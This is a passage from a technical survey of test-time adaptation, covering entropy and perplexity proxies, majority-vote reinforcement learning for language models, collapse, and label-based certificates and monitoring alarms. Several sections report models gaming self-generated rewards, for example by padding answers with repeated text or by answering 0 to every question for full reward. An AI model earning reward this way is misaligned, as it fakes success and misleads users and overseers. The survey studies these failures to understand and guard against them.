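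On these images, the entropy steps helped most where the unadapted network was weakest. They started from a network whose statistics had already been recomputed and which was nearly 80% accurate even at the highest severity, so there were few mistakes left to reinforce and still some room to improve. The result is therefore consistent with the finding that severe corruption makes a model's guesses less trustworthy.

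Tent's average accuracy on six corruptions at severities 3 and 5 rose from 83.8% with batches of 32 to 85.1% with 128, then fell slightly to 84.8% with 512. When only the statistics were recomputed, accuracy rose steadily with batch size, since larger batches give better estimates. Tent also takes one gradient step per batch, so larger batches mean fewer steps over the same images. Guha Majumdar and Saha suggest that this trade-off explains the result, but they did not vary the number of steps separately. In the theory, larger batches reduce the number of updates needed, but a fixed set of images also allows fewer updates when batches are larger.

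The separate effects can have opposite signs. On ImageNet-C images with defocus blur, Sreeram and colleagues found that recomputing the statistics lowered accuracy from 17.9% to 15.1%, while Tent, which also takes entropy steps, raised it to 27.7%. Comparing Tent only with the unadapted model would have hidden the harm from recomputing the statistics.

Even a well-aligned update can lose more accuracy than it gains if predictions have a deadline. In the same tests, the unadapted network needed 39 milliseconds per batch and Tent needed 97, mostly to compute gradients. Sreeram and colleagues simulated a stream in which a new batch arrived every 40 milliseconds and the system skipped any batch it could not reach in time. Tent processed only 41% of the batches. Its accuracy was 40.3% on those but 16.6% with skipped images counted as failures, below the unadapted network's 18.2%. Recomputing only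 the statistics took 41 milliseconds per batch and scored 30.8%.

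## Language models updated on their own answers

Language models can also update themselves on unlabelled inputs. An image classifier picks one of a fixed set of classes, but a language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and many different texts can lead to the same answer. Researchers have therefore tried other proxies, such as how well the model predicts the prompts it receives and how often its answers to the same question agree.

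### Lowering perplexity on incoming prompts

*Test-Time Learning for Large Language Models* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that trains a model on the text of the prompts themselves. The proxy is perplexity, the exponential of the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave each token. A perplexity of 20 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. The method skips prompts with a perplexity below about 20 and gives the most weight to those with the highest perplexity. It trains only a small set of added parameters.

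Training a model to predict the question can improve its answer because the same parameters are used for both. This requires the gradients for the question and the answer to agree, and Hu and colleagues assume that their inner product is not negative. When they tested this on Llama-3.1-8B with labelled question–answer pairs, it held in 98.75% of 400 batches of 50 pairs. Because the test used batch averages, the gradients may still disagree on individual questions, and the test does not show how long the agreement lasts once training begins.

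The table gives results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The score measures how much of a reference answer's wording the model reproduces, so it may reward matching style as well as correct content. In the offline runs, the model trained on the test prompts before answering them, while in the online run it updated once every 100 prompts.

| Subject | No adaptation | Tent, offline | Perplexity, offline | Perplexity, online |
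|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geography | 0.245 | 0.078 | 0.321 | 0.279 |
| Agriculture | 0.083 | 0.007 | 0.132 | 0.158 |
| Medicine | 0.127 | 0.011 | 0.237 | 0.134 |
| Finance | 0.233 | 0.037 | 0.324 | 0.246 |

Lowering perplexity helped in every case, though in medicine and finance most of the gain disappeared in the online setting. Tent's entropy loss ruined the model. Hu and colleagues attribute this to entropy minimisation not accounting for how each token depends on earlier ones. When He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) rewarded low entropy in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, the model padded its answers with repeated text, which is easy to predict and so lowers the average entropy per token. Rewarding the probability of the whole response instead made the answers too short, because that probability falls as tokens are added. Ten tokens with probability 0.9 each have a joint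 probability of 0.35, but a hundred have one of 0.00003.

### Rewarding the majority answer

Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, introduced test-time reinforcement learning, which suits questions with a short final answer. For each question, the procedure has four steps:

1. Sample 64 responses from the model, each with its reasoning and a final answer.
2. Take the most common final answer as the label. This "majority" answer need not have more than half the votes.
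3. Give 32 of the responses a reward of 1 if they match the label and 0 if they do not.
4. Update the model so that responses with an above-average reward become more likely.

They trained on each test set many times and then scored the model on the same questions, unlike in the predict-then-update loop. For AIME 2024, a school mathematics competition, they made 80 passes through the 30 questions. The table shows the average accuracy of single responses before and after training. MATH-500 is another set of mathematics problems, and GPQA contains graduate-level science questions.

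| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.6% → 10.0% | 48.6% → 63.7% | 30.8% → 34.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9% → 40.2% | 46.7% → 83.4% | 29.1% → 27.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.9% → 46.7% | 82.3% → 89.3% | 48.1% → 53.0% |

Some of the gain probably comes from finishing answers properly rather than from better reasoning. Before training, the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B solved 25.9% of the easiest MATH-500 problems and 36.3% of those of medium difficulty. Its responses to the easiest problems averaged 2,339 tokens, against a limit of 3,072. After training, they averaged 624 tokens and 71.2% were correct.

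The gap in accuracy between training with the majority reward and training on the correct answers also varies. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), the majority reward raised a small model's accuracy on MATH-500 by 1.5 points, while training on the correct answers raised it by 5.5. For a model with 7 billion parameters, the gains were 9.0 and about 10.5 points, respectively.

### One question with a wrong majority

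Suppose a model gives the right answer to a question with probability 0.35 and two wrong answers with probabilities 0.40 and 0.25. It computes these probabilities from three scores, called logits. Raising an answer's logit increases that answer's probability p at the rate p(1 − p) and reduces each other answer's probability q at the rate pq. If the vote picks the most probable answer, which is wrong here, the expected reward is the probability of that answer, while the user wants to raise the probability of the right one.

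| Logit | Gradient of the majority answer's probability | Gradient of the right answer's probability | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer | −0.140 | 0.228 | −0.032 |
| Majority answer (wrong) | 0.240 | −0.140 | −0.034 |
| Other wrong answer | −0.100 | −0.088 | 0.009 |

The inner product of the two gradients is the sum of the last column, about −0.057. A gradient step of size 1 on the majority reward raises the probability of the wrong majority answer from 40% to 49% and lowers that of the right answer from 35% to 29%. If the right answer had been the most likely one, the two gradients would have been identical.

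The inner product is negative whenever the majority answer is wrong and the right answer has a probability above zero, not only with these numbers. If the majority answer has probability p and the right answer has probability q, the inner product is pq(S − p − q), where S is the sum of the squares of all the probabilities. S is at most p, the largest probability, so S − p − q is at most −q.

This limits an explanation that Zuo and colleagues give for their results on AIME 2024. The majority answer was initially right on only 37% of the questions, yet 92% of the rewards were correct. When the majority answer was wrong, most of the other wrong responses differed from it, so they correctly received a reward of zero. But a high share of correct rewards does not reverse the gradient. If a wrong answer leads with 17%, the right answer has 5% and the rest is spread over 78 other answers, then 78%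 of the rewards are correct and the inner product is still −0.0015. Scattered answers make the harm much smaller, but any gain has to come from other questions.

Sampling more responses does not help either. In *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) separate two sources of error. The model's most likely answer may be wrong, which acts like the bias of a misleading proxy, and a limited sample may pick a different answer from the most likely one, which acts like batch noise. For questions with two possible answers, they prove that the sampling error shrinks exponentially with the number of samples. If the model is right 40% of the time, their bound implies that a vote over 65 responses is wrong at least 73% of the time, and a vote over 257 at least 99.4%. They note that, in general, nobody can detect that the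 most likely answer is wrong without outside information, because a confident majority produces the same votes whether it is right or wrong.

Repeated updates make the leading answer more and more likely. He and colleagues analyse a common version of the objective, which subtracts a penalty for moving away from the current model. If training reaches the optimum of this objective, it multiplies the odds of the majority answer by e^(1/β), where β is the strength of the penalty. With β = 1, one update takes the wrong answer in the example from 40% to 64%, and five take it to 99%, leaving the right answer with 0.6%. They also claim in Theorem 1 that the majority answer's probability converges to 1 when each round takes only a single gradient step. The listed assumptions don't guarantee this. They require only that the majority answer stays the same and its probability keeps rising, and a rising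 probability can level off below 1. Sharpening was still the usual outcome in their experiments. When they trained a model on 25 problems one at a time, with an entropy reward instead of a vote, training only strengthened the initial preference in 22 cases.

Encouraging the model to explore can keep the right answer's probability from falling to zero without making it the most likely answer. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (Hwang and Hwang, 2026) studies a related reward, the probability that another sample agrees, together with a pull of strength c toward equal probabilities. With three answers and c = 0.2, the answer that was most likely at the start ends at 84% and the others at 8% each. With c above 0.375, all three end at one third, so the right answer falls slightly from its initial 35%. On MATH-500, a bonus for rare answers prevented collapse and kept more correct answers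 among the samples, but it made single responses less accurate than the plain majority reward did.

### How other questions can outweigh a wrong vote

Training can raise accuracy above that of the original model's majority vote, which would be impossible if it only sharpened the model's answers to each question separately. Wilson, Huang and Huang (*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, 2026) point out that the original Qwen2.5-Math-7B got 66.4% on MATH-500 by voting over 64 responses, while single responses after test-time reinforcement learning reached 83.4%. As with images, a gain on one question can carry over to another because they share parameters.

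For five models, Wilson and colleagues computed two updates from the same responses, one using majority votes and the other using true answers. The average cosine between the two updates was 0.5 to 0.6 on a single question and close to 1 when the updates were summed over a large batch. In batches of 64 to 128 questions, a question's own gradient accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question.

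The harm from wrong votes depends on the directions of their errors as well as their number, because the errors add as vectors. Suppose the correct gradient on each of 256 questions has length 1, with a component of length 0.15 in a direction that all the questions share. (This roughly matches the agreement that Wilson and colleagues measured among questions whose majority answer was right.) The shared components add up to a length of 38. Now suppose the vote is wrong on 76 questions, and each wrong vote adds an error of length 1. If the errors point in unrelated directions, they largely cancel, their sum has a length of about √76, or 9, and the batch still improves the model. If the same 76 errors all point against the shared direction, their sum has a length of 76, which outweighs the 38, and the update does net harm.

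In the first training batch of Qwen3-4B-Base, the majority answer was wrong on 76 of 256 questions. To a first approximation, the update still increased expected accuracy on 82% of those 76. Even a question's own wrong vote helped slightly on average, contrary to the three-answer calculation. That calculation gives each answer a separate logit, but in a network right and wrong responses share parameters. Rewarding either may therefore teach the model, for example, to finish with a readable answer.

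Wilson and colleagues corrupted the true rewards for Qwen3-1.7B-Base to test the effect of shared errors. The table shows the estimated cosine between the resulting update and the correct update for a very large batch.

| Share of rewards flipped | Flipped at random | Flipped by response length |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| 31% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

The estimates can exceed 1 through sampling error. Flipping by length rewarded short wrong responses and penalised long correct ones on every question, so the errors reinforced each other. Majority votes behaved like the random flips. A misconception that affects many questions would presumably behave more like the length rule.

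Near-perfect agreement at each step did not produce equally good models. After 20 steps on the same questions, the accuracy of a 64-response vote on MATH-500 had risen from 74.7% to 84.5% with true answers, but only to 77.2% with majority votes. The accuracy of single responses rose by similar amounts, 26 points with true answers and 24 with majority votes. Wilson and colleagues found that the errors of successive steps had a small component in common, so they accumulated slightly faster than unrelated errors would. Their analysis ends at step 20, long before the collapses that others have reported.

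### Rising agreement, falling accuracy

He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 competition problems, once rewarding answers that matched the majority vote and once rewarding answers that matched the true answer, and tested it on three other sets. At first, the majority reward worked at least as well as the true answers. Later, the model's responses agreed with each other more and more often, but the share of correct rewards and the test accuracy both fell. They varied the sampling temperature, batch size, penalty and number of responses, and performance eventually declined in nearly every setting. Even the most stable combination collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the data.

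Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues had found the same pattern with Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same problems in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025). Accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps, then collapsed just as the majority reward jumped. The collapsed model wrote nearly random text followed by almost the same final answer, whatever the question.

A model rewarded for agreeing with itself can easily earn the reward by always giving the same answer. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives examples from Qwen2.5-3B after 846 steps of training on science questions. Asked how to prepare a sugar solution, the model correctly worked out that 68.4 g of sucrose was needed, then gave 0 as its final answer. It also answered 0 to a question about the speed of a wheel, and both answers earned the full reward.

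A model can keep its ability to reason after its answers collapse. *Co-rewarding* (2025) reports that models trained on mathematics with a majority reward scored about the same on programming and general-knowledge tests before and after collapsing, while models trained with entropy or confidence rewards scored worse afterward.

Training on a small set of questions seems to protect against collapse. When He and colleagues trained for 600 steps, the model stayed stable with 32 or 128 problems but collapsed with 512 or more. A likely reason, which Shafayat and colleagues also suggest, is that a small set runs out of questions on which the model's responses differ. Once all the responses to a question agree, none has an above-average reward, so that question produces no gradient. A large set keeps supplying questions on which the responses differ, and the model can remove all those differences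 at once by giving the same answer to every question.

A model can remain stable and still give wrong answers. He et al. also trained on 32 problems chosen because the majority vote was wrong. Accuracy on other test sets rose, but after 100 steps the vote was still wrong on all 32. For a user who adapts a model to a particular set of questions, the answers to those questions are the ones that matter. A deployed model that keeps receiving new questions may be closer to the experiments with large training sets than to those with small ones. These collapse experiments used models with at most 8 billion parameters, so they do not show whether much larger models would behave the same way.

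### Assumptions that fail for language models

Language models violate the assumptions behind the recovery times and bias floor in the theory of Zhou and colleagues, so those results are only an analogy here and do not bound the models' behavior. The theory's argument for a single small step still applies, since it needs only smoothness near the current parameters.

The majority reward does not give a strongly convex proxy loss. On one question, the loss never reaches a minimum, as with the entropy of a single prediction. Over many questions, a model can get the full reward by always answering 0, always answering 1, or answering every question correctly, whereas a strongly convex loss has only one minimum.

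The task loss can also violate the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, which guarantees a large gradient wherever the loss is far above its minimum. Here the task loss is the probability of a wrong answer, which training on true answers reduces. After the five updates in the three-answer example, the loss is 0.994 but its gradient has a length of only 0.008. The condition's constant μ could then be at most 0.00003, which makes the bias floor ζ/(2αμ) useless as a limit on the damage.

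The updates also do not stay close to the starting model. The assumptions need to hold only within a fixed distance of that model, but Shafayat and colleagues saw the output distribution move sharply away from the original when the model collapsed.

Finally, the proxy changes with the model. In the three-answer example, raising the right answer's logit by 0.14 puts it in the lead, so an update driven by other questions can turn a harmful reward into a perfectly aligned one. The reverse can also happen. Defining the proxy as the probability of whichever answer currently leads makes it a fixed function of the parameters, but not a smooth one, because its gradient jumps where two answers tie. The results on drifting data do not cover a proxy that changes in response to the updates, because in those results it changes with the data.

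Taking all the votes from the original model would keep the proxy fixed during training. Shafayat and colleagues found that this made training much more stable, with accuracy comparable to training on votes from the changing model. Wilson and colleagues found that the frozen model's labels were nearly as accurate as the changing model's, but produced far less of the update that true answers would give.

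## What labels and other evidence add

A user can distinguish the plus world from the minus world with a few dozen labels, but not with any amount of unlabelled data. After the shift, the labels average 0.2 in the plus world and −0.2 in the minus world, with a standard deviation of about 1 in both, so the average of n randomly chosen labels has a standard deviation of about 1/√n. A user who picks the world by the sign of that average is wrong 5% of the time with 68 labels and 1% with 136. If the averages were 0.1 and −0.1, reaching 5% would take 271 labels.

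A user will rarely know that only two worlds are possible, but setting θ to the average of n labels doesn't require knowing this. The average excess risk of this method over the task optimum is 1/(2n), which is above the bias floor of 0.02 when n is below 25. In the running example, a user with ten labels would therefore do better to ignore them and minimise the proxy.

Using both the labels and the proxy is better than using either alone. Suppose the user knows that the task optimum lies within 0.2 of the proxy optimum, which is at zero. Multiplying the label average by n/(n + 25) pulls it toward the proxy optimum and reduces the worst-case average excess risk to 0.5/(n + 25).

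| Labels | Labels alone | Labels and proxy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0.020 |
| 10 | 0.050 | 0.014 |
| 25 | 0.020 | 0.010 |
| 75 | 0.007 | 0.005 |

If the proxy's optimum lies within 0.2 of the task optimum, as assumed here, the proxy is as useful as 25 labels. If the distance were sure to be at most 0.1, it would be as useful as 100. The user still needs a reason to believe that the 0.2 bound holds.

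### Choosing which inputs to label

In active test-time adaptation, the algorithm asks for the labels of a few inputs as they arrive. Gui, Li and Ji (2024), in *Active Test-Time Adaptation*, prove an error bound that shows the same trade-off between biased data and scarce labels. Let λ be the share of the training examples that come from the original data and w the weight they receive. The excess error on the new data is then at most

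wA + B√(w²/λ + (1 − w)²/(1 − λ)),

where A measures how much the two distributions differ and B is the sampling error. Without labels, the bound is A + B. Weighting every example equally (w = λ) lowers it to λA + B, so any labels at all improve the bound. The improvement can be small. If 100 of 2,000 examples are labelled new inputs, equal weighting removes only 5% of A. Ignoring the original data removes all of A but multiplies B by 4.5. B also grows with the complexity of the model, and for a deep network it is far too large to be useful unless, as Gui and colleagues assume, fine-tuning is like learning a much simpler model.

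SimATTA sorts incoming images by the entropy of the model's predictions. A frozen copy of the original model assigns pseudo-labels to the low-entropy images, which stand in for the original training data so that the adapting model does not forget what it learned. The algorithm groups the high-entropy images into clusters and obtains the label of one image from each new cluster. It then trains the model on both the pseudo-labeled and the labeled images.

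They tested it on PACS, which contains photographs, art, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of objects. They trained the model on photographs and then gave it the other three in turn. The table gives its accuracy on the images as they arrived.

| Method | Art | Cartoons | Sketches |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 59.4% | 28.0% | 42.9% |
| Recomputed statistics only | 68.1% | 64.9% | 54.6% |
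| Tent | 67.3% | 64.6% | 44.7% |
| SimATTA, under 300 labels | 76.9% | 70.9% | 75.4% |

Most of the gain seems to come from having labels, and less from how SimATTA picks the images. After the whole stream, SimATTA's accuracy on the three kinds of image was 84.7%, 83.1% and 83.8%. Training on 300 images chosen at random gave 81.2%, 80.8% and 84.3%. However, random selection could draw on the whole test set, while SimATTA had to choose from small batches as they arrived.

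A model that keeps minimising entropy can still fail when it is given labels. On a corrupted version of Tiny ImageNet, Gui and colleagues gave Tent and similar methods labels for 4,500 randomly chosen images, and gave SimATTA about 4,000 labels. SimATTA averaged 28.9% accuracy, and the best of the other methods averaged 12.2%. With ten updates per batch, Tent's accuracy fell to 0.5%, which is chance level for 200 classes.

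### Asking only whether a prediction is right

In *Test-Time Adaptation with Binary Feedback*, Lee, Chottananurak and colleagues (2025) ask only whether the model's prediction is correct, which takes less time than choosing a label. They cite a 2010 study in which human annotators took an average of 11.7 seconds to choose among 50 classes, with a 12.7% error rate, and 1.6 seconds to make a yes-or-no comparison, with a 0.8% error rate.

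A yes-or-no answer about the model's prediction identifies the class only if the answer is "yes", since a "no" rules out just one of the fifty classes. Suppose the model is right half the time and its mistakes fall evenly on the other classes. A full label then carries 3.8 bits of information and a yes-or-no answer carries 1 bit, but the yes-or-no question is quick enough to yield nearly twice as much information per second of the annotator's time. It loses this advantage when the model is right less than about a fifth of the time, because the answer is then usually "no" and carries little information. Binary feedback is therefore least efficient after the most severe shifts, when the model is least accurate.

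BiTTA, the method of Lee and colleagues, runs each input through the network several times with random units switched off and averages the predictions. For the inputs where this average gives the predicted class the lowest probability, it uses feedback on whether the prediction is correct, with a reward of 1 if it is and −1 if it is not. For the remaining inputs, the reward is 1 if the prediction matches the top class of the averaged predictions and 0 otherwise, so the model learns nothing from inputs where the two differ.

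In the three-answer example from the previous section, a step on the majority reward raised a wrong answer from 40% to 49%. If a user marks that answer wrong, the same step with its sign reversed instead lowers it from 40% to 32% and raises the right answer from 35% to 41%, which puts the right answer in the lead.

BiTTA was 13.3 percentage points more accurate on average than earlier methods, including active ones, across several sets of corrupted images and changes of visual style. On CIFAR-10-C, it also beat SimATTA when SimATTA was given full labels. Since a full label also reveals whether the prediction was right, BiTTA's advantage there must come from how it trains on the feedback.

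Both methods get labels for uncertain inputs and train on confident predictions as if they were correct. Corti and colleagues traced misaligned gradients to confident mistakes, which these methods are least likely to get labels for. Gui and colleagues acknowledge that training on such mistakes may reinforce them, and suggest correcting them as a possible remedy.

Niu and colleagues list tools and environments, as well as people, as sources of feedback. For example, if a language model writes a program that fails its tests, the failure counts as a "no" without an annotator.

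### When a shift is large enough to correct

A user who only wants to know whether to adapt may not need labels. Jhawar and Wang analyse this choice in a model where each input is a single number and the two classes are equally common, centred at −μ and μ with standard deviation σ. The original classifier's threshold is zero. After deployment, every input shifts by δ. The user can either leave the threshold at zero (KEEP) or move it to the average of n unlabelled inputs (RECENTER).

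The error depends only on the distance between the threshold and the true midpoint of the classes, and for small distances the added error grows with the square. KEEP's threshold is off by δ. RECENTER's is off by the sampling error of the average, whose mean square is (μ² + σ²)/n. The two options are therefore about equally good when

δ = √(μ² + σ²)/√n.

Jhawar and Wang prove that each n has exactly one critical shift, which is close to this value when n is large. KEEP is better for smaller shifts and RECENTER for larger ones.

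With μ = 2 and σ = 1, the critical shift is about 0.22 for 100 inputs and 0.45 for 25. With 100 inputs, RECENTER has an error of 2.5% at any shift, while KEEP has an error of 2.3% at a shift of 0.1 and 8.0% at a shift of 1. Four fifths of the sampling variance comes from chance differences in the number of inputs from each class, so a stream sorted by class would make RECENTER much less reliable than the formula implies.

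An average of 1 does not prove that the inputs have moved by 1. It could also arise because the positive class now makes up 75% of the inputs. This changes the verdict:

| Why the average is 1 | Error with KEEP | Error with RECENTER | Best threshold | Lowest error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every input moved by 1 | 8.0% | 2.3% | 1 | 2.3% |
| 75% of inputs are positive | 2.3% | 11.9% | −0.27 | 1.9% |

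RECENTER uses the exact average here. Extra positive inputs pull the average to the right, but the best threshold moves to the left because a borderline input is now more likely to be positive. RECENTER therefore moves the threshold the wrong way. Jhawar and Wang prove that this happens for every change in class balance in their model. Feature matching failed for the same reason in the earlier Ada-ReAlign example.

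A user who knows only the average of the inputs cannot choose correctly in both cases, but the variance of the inputs is 5 if they have all moved and 4 if the class balance has changed. With enough inputs, the user can therefore use the variance to choose correctly without labels, provided that one of these two explanations is true.

### The same images in a different order

Jhawar and Wang also tested the choice on real images. The options were to leave the network alone, recompute its normalisation statistics, or adapt it with Tent, DeYO or ROID. They built pairs of streams from the same images, one in random order and one in which neighbouring images were correlated. The best option differed between the two orders in 157 of 270 pairs on CIFAR-100-C, and in 33 of 36 on DomainNet-126, where the shifts are natural, such as from photographs to sketches. In a subset of the CIFAR tests, reducing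 the batch size from 200 to 20 changed the best option half the time.

Any summary of the images that ignores their order is the same for both streams in a pair, so a selector that relies only on such a summary must make the same choice for both. Jhawar and Wang trained selectors on some kinds of shift and tested them on others. The table gives the regret in percentage points, defined here as the average extra error compared with the best option for each stream.

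| Basis for the choice | CIFAR-100-C | DomainNet-126 |
|---|---|---|
| Never adapt | 4.98 | 1.93 |
| Summary that ignores order | 1.25 | 1.93 |
| Summary that includes order | 0.31 | 0.03 |

On DomainNet-126, eleven numbers describing how the original model's confidence, entropy and predicted classes vary between successive groups of 32 images were enough for a selector to choose whether and how to adapt. The choice was easy, however, because the selector had to do little more than recognise correlation. Leaving the model alone was best on all 36 correlated streams, and ROID was best on most of the others.

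The advantage disappeared on CIFAR streams with a randomised structure. Selectors trained and tested on these streams had a regret of 0.34 points with order-aware evidence. MORPHEUS, an earlier selector that uses the geometry of the network's features and ignores order, had a regret of 0.21 points. Which evidence helps therefore depends on how the deployments differ, which a user has to anticipate. These selectors also depend on labels indirectly, because they learned from earlier streams where labels had shown the best option.

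### Accepting an update only with proof

Ariq and colleagues propose a stricter rule. The user replaces the old model only if an upper confidence bound on the difference in error on the new data (new model minus old) is below zero by a chosen margin. The bound sums the difference in error on the original data, the effect of the change in inputs, and the effect of any change in the label probabilities. Labelled original data and unlabelled new inputs can be enough to estimate the first two, but the third needs the assumption or labelled audit mentioned earlier.

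Their main improvement is to track the direction of the change in inputs. Suppose there are two kinds of input. The new model's error is 96 points lower than the old model's on the first kind and 96 points higher on the second. The first kind makes up 20% of the original data and 80% of the new data, so the new model is 57.6 points worse than the old one on the original data and 57.6 points better on the new data. The change in inputs has therefore improved the new model's error relative to the old model's by 115.2 points. A bound that uses only the size of the change has to allow for 115.2 points in the harmful direction, so it limits how much worse the new model could be to 172.8 points, which is useless. In a simulation with these differences in error, the directional certificate accepted the update in all 1,000 runs and the size-only certificate in none. Neither accepted a harmful update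 used as a control.

A user who relies on the directional certificate can still reject good updates. In another simulation, the new model was 9.8 points better, but the average upper bound was 3.8 points above zero, so the user would have kept the old model.

Ariq and colleagues then used Covertype, a dataset for predicting the type of forest on a plot of land. Under some geographic shifts, adapting without a certificate raised the error by up to 2.75 points, and by up to 5.66 points in an exploratory test with more candidate models. The certificate rejected every update on this dataset, including these harmful ones, so the result was the same as never adapting. This shows that the rule is safe, but not that the certificate can tell good updates from bad ones on real data. A direct comparison using 10,000 labels from the new data found some improvements of less than a point.

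The bound is vacuous for neural networks. To apply it to image classifiers adapted with Tent, Ariq and colleagues sorted the network's features into 32 groups, but predictions still vary within a group. The bound's allowance for this variation averaged 45.9 points, well above the roughly 25 points Tent gained in the benchmark tests described earlier. The bound rejected every update, and they report the experiment only to diagnose this limitation.

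Comparing the two models directly may take few labels, because only the inputs on which they disagree matter. Suppose there are two classes, the models disagree on 10% of inputs, and the adapted model is right on 64% of those. Its error is then 2.8 points lower than the original model's. By the same calculation as for the plus and minus worlds, labelling about 35 of the disagreements is enough to identify the better model with 95% probability. Ariq and colleagues also concentrate labels on disagreements. In one test, the models disagreed on about 1% of inputs. They searched about 200,000 unlabelled inputs to find 2,000 disagreements, and labelling these reduced the average uncertainty about the label probabilities from ±0.58 to ±0.03.

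### Alarms for a model that is already adapting

A model may deteriorate after the user decides to let it adapt. To detect this, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation*, designed an alarm that should go off when the average error since deployment exceeds the original model's error on the original data by more than a chosen tolerance. Its confidence bounds hold at all times simultaneously, so the user can check after every batch and still limit the probability of ever having a false alarm.

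The difficulty is to estimate the error without labels. Schirmer and colleagues flag a prediction as a likely mistake when the model's confidence is below a threshold. By simple counting,

error rate = share flagged − share flagged but right + share wrong but not flagged.

Only the share of predictions flagged can be observed, so the error bound relies on the assumption that the share of predictions that are flagged but correct, averaged over the stream, is no larger than it was on the original data plus the average share that are wrong but not flagged. The average error rate is then at least the average share flagged minus the share that were flagged but correct on the original data.

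For example, suppose that 4% of predictions on the original data are flagged but right. If the method flags 40% of predictions after a shift, its estimate of the error rate is at least 36%. But the model may have become less confident without becoming much less accurate. If 30% of predictions are flagged but right and 2% are missed mistakes, the true error rate is 12% (10% flagged and 2% missed). The assumption fails because 30% is more than 4% plus 2%, and the alarm may be false, which can't be detected without labels.

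Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee covers only false alarms. A confident mistake raises the error without raising the share flagged, so the alarm may not go off. Schirmer and colleagues reduce this risk by recalculating the threshold for each adapted model on labelled original data. If the model has collapsed to a single class, it is wrong on most of the original data too, and the new threshold will tend to flag nearly everything. But a model that still works on the original data and makes confident mistakes on the new data can still go undetected.

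The alarm also uses the average error since deployment, so it responds slowly to a late failure. Suppose the error is 10% on the original data and for the first 1,000 batches, then jumps to 50%, and the tolerance is 5 percentage points. The average doesn't exceed 15% until 143 more batches have passed. Within these limits, Schirmer and colleagues report that the alarm detected excessive error reliably, without false alarms, across a range of datasets, shifts and adaptation methods.

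### Detecting a change in entropy

Bar, Shaer and Romano (2024), in *Protected Test-Time Adaptation via Online Entropy Matching*, monitor the distribution of prediction entropies instead of the error. They rank each new entropy against those on the original data, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest. If the distribution has not changed, the ranks are uniform and average ½.

The test is a betting game that starts with a wealth of 1. After each input, it multiplies the wealth by 1 + b(rank − ½), where b is a bet between −2 and 2 chosen from earlier ranks. If the ranks are uniform, the game is fair, and the wealth has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. If every rank were 0.7 and b were 1, the wealth would pass 20 after 17 inputs.

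These bets can detect only a change in the average rank, and that change may be only weakly related to the error. In the threshold example with μ = 2 and σ = 1, moving every input by 1 raises the error from 2.3% to 8.0%. It also makes predictions more confident for one class and less confident for the other. These effects nearly cancel, leaving the average rank at 0.496, so the test would need tens of thousands of inputs to detect the shift. With class centres at −1 and 1, the same shift lowers the average rank to 0.44, and the test would need only a few hundred inputs.

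Bar and colleagues also use the bets to adapt the model. For each input, they calculate a target entropy that fits the original distribution better, then take a gradient step that moves the prediction's entropy toward it. When the entropies already match, little needs correcting. In a demonstration with class centres at −1 and 1, minimising entropy made the classifier predict one class for every input, even without a shift. Entropy matching left the classifier almost unchanged when there was no shift and restored its original accuracy after a shift of 1.

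The method assumes that each new input is a transformed version of an original one and keeps the same label probabilities, which excludes changes in class balance. If 75% of inputs become positive in the threshold example, the distribution of entropies stays the same because the two classes are symmetric. The test then detects nothing and the threshold stays at zero, which is at least better than recentering. Neither this test nor the risk alarm can distinguish the plus world from the minus world.

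### Keeping several adapted models

Different runs of the same method can reach equally low entropy with very different accuracy. Shamsi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification*, ran DeYO five times on ImageNet images with heavy zoom blur, one image at a time, changing only the random seed.

| Run | Final entropy | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
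| 1 | 0.247 | 45.1% |
| 2 | 0.241 | 34.6% |
| 3 | 0.245 | 41.8% |
| 4 | 0.249 | 32.9% |
| 5 | 0.244 | 37.5% |

Choosing the run with the lowest entropy would have selected the second-worst model. The theory of Zhou and colleagues assumes a strongly convex proxy, which excludes this situation.

Shamsi and colleagues instead adapt several copies of the model's normalisation parameters and average their predictions. They also add a loss term that rewards differences between the copies, for example in their predictions. On zoom blur, averaging alone raised accuracy from a mean of 38.4% for single runs to 47.2%, higher than the best of the five runs. Rewarding different predictions raised it to 54.8%. Across all 15 corruptions, accuracy rose less, from 60.6% to 62.2% with averaging alone and 63.4% with the extra term.

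Averaging adapted copies of a network doesn't help when all the copies fail in the same way. In a test with changing class frequencies, a single adapted network was 1.0% accurate on foggy images, and a simple average of the copies was 1.4% accurate. The best variant reached 15.8%, but the network without adaptation was 33.6% accurate.

The copies add no information about the labels, so they can't lower the bias floor, but a user with a few labels can choose among them. About 85 labels would be enough to tell the best of the five runs from the worst with 95% probability, even if the two runs' mistakes were unrelated.
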